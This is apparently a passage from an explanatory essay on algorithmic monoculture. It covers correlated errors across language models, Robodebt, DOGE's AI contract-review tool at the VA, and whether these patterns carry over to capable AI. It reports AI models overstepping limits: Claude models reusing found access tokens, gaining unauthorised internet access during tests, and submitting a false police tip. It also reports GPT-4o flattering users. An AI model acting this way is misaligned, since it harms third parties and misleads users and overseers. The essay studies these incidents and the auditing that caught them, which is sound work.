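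In the second simulation, each firm had a single vacancy. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all the firms used one model, because the applicants it favoured had several offers to choose from. The firms did best when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models overlapped more than randomly chosen ones, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its own model of a hiring market.

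### How often models make the same mistake

The five institutions might buy five different models, which would help only if the models made different mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, called Helm, by Stanford University. They took pairs of models, looked only at questions both had got wrong, and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

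| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company overlapped more in their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection to the other.

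The chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen, which underestimates how often models would agree by chance. A good exam question has one wrong option that many people choose, and two models that both choose it need not have anything else in common. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead estimated chance from the wrong answers that other models gave to the same question. They compared 38 models on ten sets of questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement on wrong answers. Agreement averaged 0.167 among the fifth of pairs whose writing was most alike in structure and 0.086 among the fifth least alike. By this stricter standard, the models still share mistakes more often than chance, but the overlap is much smaller than the leaderboard figures suggest.

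Overlap between pairs can also understate how often everyone fails together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine got 51 of 1,000 items wrong, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent voters that would carry the same information:

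9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Panels of ten people scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure. People also share mistakes, as caseworkers trained from the same manual do, but apparently less than these models do. The comparison somewhat favours people, because Kohli treated the answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators as correct.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), about two and a half times the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. The exact ratio deserves little weight, because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would make all the models look wrong at once.

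Some tests come closer to the judgements institutions make. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three leading companies' models on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody expected gives every forecaster an error in the same direction. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) tested hiring decisions by models from ten providers. Among models trained to be useful as assistants, every model rejected the same 17.3% of applicants, compared with 5.6% for the base versions without that training. The share of applicants rejected by every model also varied between demographic groups, from 12.2% to 21.7%.

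### What makes the mistakes differ

Buying a second model from a different vendor may reduce shared mistakes only slightly. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another method of reading the models, those from different families did slightly worse than those from the same family. This can happen because the rate at which two models fail together depends on their individual error rates as well as on the correlation, as the formula above shows, so a less accurate second model can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. In each of Kohli's three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies.

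Rewording the instructions barely changed the number of effective votes among Kohli's nine models, which stayed between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) found that step-by-step prompting and using a specialised model each widened the range of topics raised in writing about climate change, but models can cover more topics and still get the same questions wrong.

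Choosing models deliberately does a little better. Tieman and Markou picked groups of five models that structured their answers to unrelated prompts differently from one another, and let each group vote. These groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups, so most of the errors remained.

Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, but building systems on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects. How a firm adapts a shared model can matter more than the fact that it is shared. Retraining the whole model for each task led to less overlap in who the systems failed than keeping it fixed and training only a simple final layer.

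Institutions that share a vendor may still use different models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) examined real recommendations at 156 employers that bought screening from pymetrics. About 26% of applications from Black candidates went to models that disadvantaged Black applicants, so most went to pymetrics models that did not.

Whether institutions make the same mistakes probably depends most on the evidence each gives its model. A bank that asks for payslips and an agency that relies on annual tax data could use identical software and reach opposite conclusions about the same woman. But if her employer reported the wrong end date for her job, five institutions with five unrelated models could all make the same mistake by trusting that record. An agency worried about common errors should check which records it shares with others before checking which company sold it the model.

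### One update that reached everyone

When many people use one system, a single change can reach all of them at once, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

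OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Its standard tests looked good, and so did a trial with a small share of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead. Flattery could itself improve the trial's results, just as Robodebt's fault could improve the results of its pilot.

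OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28, and the process took about a day. The correction lag was therefore about four days, compared with more than three years for Robodebt. Central control and the obviousness of the fault made the quick repair possible. Anyone could see the chatbot praising a terrible idea, and users posted examples online, whereas a bank's wrongful refusal is as hard to spot as a false debt.

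Institutions that buy access to a model can often stay on a fixed version instead of taking each update as it comes out. If they update at different times, and the first to update tells the others what it finds, the result is a staged rollout.

Sharing an AI model can also have benefits, as Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, shows. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

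But every car in the fleet can share the failures that remain. In June 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of cars after some had driven past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered another construction closure. Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide, for the second time that year. On November 20, it announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over manual traffic control (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). The two recalls covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, and ten days later one of the faults still had no fix (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*,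 2026).

When one human driver misreads a closure sign, that is little evidence that other drivers will too, so nobody would take every driver off the freeway because of it. Waymo could take all its own cars off the freeways, where they were failing, while they kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

If a shared model brought an equally large improvement to the five institutions in the example, cutting wrong rejections by 82%, from 10% to 1.8%, the total would fall from 50,000 to 9,000. But all 9,000 would fall on the same 1,800 people, whom every institution would reject. With independent mistakes at the old rate, only one person would be wrongly rejected by all five. If a rejection means only a lost afternoon and another application, the old arrangement may be better despite its 41,000 extra mistakes. If each rejection does serious harm, as a false fraud finding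 does, the shared model is better, but the institutions need some other way to find the 1,800 people.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture may make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the results come directly from one algorithm. Other errors should also be easier to detect and remove, and one repair by the developer reaches every institution. But the developer usually doesn't know whom each agency, insurer or bank turned down while the fault was there, so each institution would have to find those people in its own files and decide their cases again.

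## Does the pattern carry over to capable AI?

Robodebt grew so large because five conditions held at once: the same error affected every similar case, each extra case cost the department almost nothing, correction took years, people who did not respond lost by default, and the institution would not stop. Fixed rules were enough to produce all five. The language models that institutions can buy in late 2026 can also read a whole file, write to an employer and check finished decisions. These abilities weaken some of the conditions and leave others unchanged.

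| Condition | In the welfare cases | With capable AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Common error | Averaging misjudged everyone with irregular earnings | Transfers in altered form |
| Near-zero marginal cost | 783,000 planned interventions in a year, up from about 20,000 by hand | Transfers |
| Slow correction | Over three years in Australia, almost two in Michigan | Transfers in altered form |
| Default that harms the silent | No reply led to an averaged debt or a fraud finding | Depends on deployment choices |
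| Institution that will not stop | Australian officials had legal warnings and carried on | Transfers |

The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt warned that AI could do this kind of damage faster and on a larger scale. There is still little evidence to test that forecast. One of the better-documented cases involves an American tool for cancelling contracts.

### Two thousand "munchable" contracts

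In February 2025 President Donald Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had about 76,000. Spending an hour on each would have taken about 500 people working full-time for the whole 30 days. On March 17 Sahil Lavingia started work at the VA for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. Lavingia was a software engineer with no experience in health care or government. According to ProPublica, he finished the first version of an AI tool for the review on his second day.

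The tool sent the first 10,000 characters of each contract to a language model from OpenAI. Lavingia said he had to use an older model because the VA already had a contract for it. The model extracted details such as the contract's value, then classified the contract by whether it was "munchable", his word for one the VA could cancel. ProPublica examined his instructions to the model with outside experts. He told it to spare "direct patient care" and to flag work that VA staff could easily take over, but he did not explain which services were essential or which contracts federal law required.

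The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts, including internet connections for VA offices, which it classified as too remote from patient care, and a core part of the VA's purchasing system. It flagged over 500 on the grounds that staff could do the work, although the VA had a hiring freeze. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Those values total about $37 billion, and sorting the results by value would have revealed the repeated figure.

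One contract paid for the upkeep of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model filled in every field as "not found", then classified the contract as meeting the criteria because there was no evidence of a medical purpose. MiDAS also counted missing information against people, but the agency had written that rule, whereas here the model seems to have added it to fill a gap in the instructions.

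This is why the shared error carries over in a different form. Fixed rules repeat an error exactly, and an expert who obtains the rules can find it by reading them. A language model may judge two similar contracts differently, and no line of code explains why. But all the flags came from one set of instructions, and nearly every justification mentioned direct patient care. The errors cluster around a vague phrase, which makes it harder to work out afterwards which decisions the phrase affected. If several institutions use models that tend to make the same mistakes, similar errors can also appear beyond one agency.

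The low marginal cost carries over without any such change and, if anything, applies to more kinds of work. Robodebt could only compare numbers in two databases, so an officer still had to handle any case that required reading a document. A language model can read those documents at low marginal cost too.

### Who checked the list

Lavingia said the VA cancelled no contract "without human review" and that its staff corrected the wrong values. The VA said its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed each decision several times. Lavingia also said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says."

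VA employees described a less reassuring process. Some could not tell who made the final decision on a contract. Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to end. One internal email limited the defence to 255 characters, which is a sentence or two, although a contract may run to hundreds of pages.

ProPublica reports that the VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all, and that Democrats on the Senate's veterans committee later counted 655. At least two dozen of the cancelled contracts were on the tool's list, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used to develop cancer treatments. Even if all 655 had been on the list, about two-thirds of the flagged contracts would still have been in force, so a flag did not automatically lead to cancellation. But the lists the VA gave Congress were incomplete, and outsiders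 could not tell whether reviewers had decided to keep the other contracts or had not yet reached them.

The instructions did change in response to mistakes, but ProPublica found that the clarifications all concerned contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a DOGE colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If nobody corrects the wrongly flagged contracts as well, each revision makes the list longer, whether or not the added contracts belong on it.

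Lavingia published a version of his code, whereas the Australian department did not publish Robodebt's rules while that scheme was running. Contractors who found the code wrote to ask him why they had lost their contracts or how to keep them. Published code can help a company whose staff can read it, but a claimant with a false debt would usually need someone else to read it for her.

### What a better model could fix

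Many of these errors came from an old model that was given only a few pages. A model from late 2026 could read the whole contract and would probably identify ceiling lifts as something a hospital needs. Such a model could also have prevented many of Robodebt's false debts. Ms H's file showed when she had left her job, and a capable model that read it would have had a good chance of detecting this.

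If the file contained no such evidence, the model could ask for payslips, write to the employer, send a reminder and read the replies. It could do this for every case, whereas officers once had time for only a fraction of them. Robodebt's central shortcut would therefore no longer save much money, which is the strongest argument against carrying the welfare pattern over to AI.

How much this helps depends on whether the agency uses the savings to take on more cases. Suppose careful reading cuts the share of wrong decisions from 20% to 2% (invented figures). If the agency still handled its old 20,000 cases a year, its wrong decisions would fall from 4,000 to 400, but if it took on 783,000, they would rise to 15,660.

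Employers close and payroll systems change, so no model, however capable, will find everyone's records. When the evidence runs out, the agency chooses whether its default is to drop the case or send a bill. Cheap enquiries make it easier to afford the lenient default, because fewer cases end without evidence. But Robodebt used averaging in more than half the debts it calculated in its later years, so an agency with a savings target would still be tempted to bill people who do not answer.

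### When the model goes looking for evidence

A system that pursues payslips also has to recognize when to stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models took unintended actions on real websites. In one case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the map's server. In another, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

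Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. A benefits agency would want a persistent system to chase missing payslips, but not to log in to an employer's payroll database with a password it had found.

In the most widely reported case, Anthropic ran a test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, another of its models, made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On July 18, 2026, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide. It filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area at the time, though the page contained no description. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms.

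The harm was slight. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records classed the tip as spam and that nobody forwarded it to the police. Anthropic says that all the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. One false tip is also a much smaller error than 400,000 false debts. But the model filled an empty form with something plausible, which is roughly what income averaging did with missing payslips. An agency that asked a model to complete missing earnings records without forbidding estimates could get plausible guesses in every incomplete file.

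### Searching 481 million transcripts

Anthropic found the false tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police on October 7. The police department called the delay "unacceptable". The errors in Australia and Michigan took much longer than two and a half months to correct, but Anthropic was testing its own model, so it did not have to wait for a claimant to complain or an employer to answer.

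An earlier investigation gives a better idea of what AI can do for auditing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concerns four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One outside partner had built all the tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environment to the open internet.

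Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what the model did, and found three incidents. In August, it came across a set of transcripts the search had missed, in which the model also had internet access. These included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

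People reviewing the 9.2 million transcripts at five minutes each would have needed about 770,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. A sample of a few dozen files can reveal a common error like income averaging, but a search of every transcript is valuable for finding rare errors. If one transcript in a million contains a false tip, auditors would need a random sample of about 3 million to have a 95% chance of finding one.

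Someone still has to decide where to search and what counts as a problem. Anthropic's first search failed because it left out relevant transcripts. Anthropic published the results of its larger search on September 9, almost three weeks before it discovered the false police tip. That search looked for intrusions, so a model filling in a public form might not have counted even if the transcript was included. The reviewing model can also share the faults of the model it reviews. An AI auditor that accepted averaged income as proof would have approved Robodebt's false debts, and done so faster than a human could.

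### Faster appeals, the same courts

The legal part of the correction lag is harder to shorten. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint et al., 2026) argues that the law answers questions about AI agents' conduct slowly and only after the event, and cites Robodebt as an example of automated harm without adequate legal control. The paper also describes a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents, including one in July. The suit was filed four months after the alleged July attack, and Bauserman's case took more than eight years to finish.

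They propose registering every AI agent to a legally responsible person and checking each action against machine-readable legal rules before the agent takes it. An authorised person could also revoke an agent's permission to act. If the department had written the rules for Robodebt, it would presumably have encoded its own reading of the Social Security Act, and every averaged debt would have passed the check. The proposal would have helped if a court or an independent regulator had controlled the rule on proving income, and if tribunal rulings against the department had changed that rule.

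Claimants can use AI too. A chatbot could have explained averaging to the people who assumed that Centrelink must be right and helped them write an appeal in a few minutes, which would have made the error visible sooner. But the old tribunal would have needed more than three years to hear even a tenth of the people in the Federal Court case. If people can appeal faster, tribunals also need a faster way to decide many similar appeals together, or the delay will move to the tribunal.

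Slow correction therefore carries over to capable AI, but in a different form. An institution that keeps good records can search them in weeks, but if it disputes the error, the people affected still have to wait for a court.

### Would a model have stopped Robodebt?

Robodebt's officials already had legal reasoning to draw on, first from the government lawyers' early doubts and later from Carney's rulings. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they had decided not to, so that a warning could not remain a draft indefinitely. A capable model might well have answered correctly if asked whether averaging could prove a debt, but its answer would have gone to officials who already had that advice. Better reasoning inside the system would have helped only if it could halt the scheme.

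A model could, in principle, refuse to apply an unlawful rule. If one model handled every case, its refusal would stop all of them, whereas an employee who refused could stop only her own, and a colleague could take those over. But the department would choose the model and write its instructions, and could change either. DOGE's revisions to the contracts tool show how easily the people in charge can push a model towards the result they want.

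A model can also be wrong to refuse. If it misread the law and stopped issuing debts, it would cost the government money, but if it stopped issuing benefits, hundreds of thousands of people could be left without income on the same day. It would be safer to use the model as another trigger for a circuit breaker, let it halt only actions against people, and have someone independent decide whether to restart them.

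After its own incidents, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This shows that an institution can stop when it wants to, but stopping tests is much easier than stopping a programme whose savings are already in the national budget. A more capable model does not make a minister more willing to give up those savings, so the unwillingness to stop carries over to AI unchanged.

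### Do institutions need people to keep them honest?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) suggests that this unwillingness could grow. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because they need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI gradually takes over that work, institutions can keep running while responding less to what people want. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. People lose influence as the replacements accumulate, even if each one looks sensible by itself.

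Robodebt supports part of this argument. Fewer officers dealt with individual cases, so fewer people inside the department heard the explanations that would have revealed false debts. The department still had to hire so many people to answer its phones that the scheme cost far more than planned. An AI system that took those calls might have shortened the wait without correcting the false debts. It could also have removed much of the expense, and with it one of the few financial reasons to reconsider the scheme.

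The historical cases also give reasons for doubt. In the Netherlands, human officials and judges applied the all-or-nothing childcare rule for more than a decade, so dependence on human staff did not protect those parents. Many of Robodebt's victims were workers and taxpayers, and that did not protect them either. A court case ended Robodebt. Courts, elections and a free press can still restrain a government that no longer needs many clerks. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that, in the long run, these protections also depend on people's economic and political influence. That may be right, but a few years of welfare automation are not enough evidence to tell.

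### Slow adoption and fast misuse

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect much slower change. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish between inventing a method, building products from it and getting institutions to adopt them. Procedures, training and laws have to change before organisations can make full use of a new technology, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest effects to take decades. They point out that many systems for making high-stakes decisions about individuals still use simple, decades-old statistical methods.

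If they are right about adoption, there should be time to test each use of AI before the next one, and Utah's staged pilots of AI prescribing are consistent with this. Rapid model progress since 2025 does not refute their argument, which is about how fast institutions change. Blycha and colleagues believe that staff at most organisations already use AI agents without approval, which would mean that adoption is happening faster than organisations officially planned, but they give no figures.

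The contracts tool fits the reply less well. The VA was slow to adopt newer technology, so Lavingia had only an older model to work with, but he still had a tool running by his second day. Slow procurement made the model worse without making its use more cautious. Average adoption across the economy is also a poor guide to the size of the largest error, because a single big agency that rushes can affect hundreds of thousands of people while every other institution waits.

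The VA itself wanted to go further. In March 2025 a senior VA official told DOGE that the department received over 2 million disability claims a year and took an average of 130 days to decide them. A small pilot had helped it decide 3% of recent claims in under 30 days, and the official hoped to use AI and other automation to raise that to 30% and beyond. Veterans who wait four months for a decision have good reason to want this. At 2 million claims a year, fast decisions would rise from about 60,000 to 600,000. The same error in 2% of them would then affect 12,000 veterans a year instead of 1,200, so the VA should have audit results from each stage of the expansion before it starts the next.
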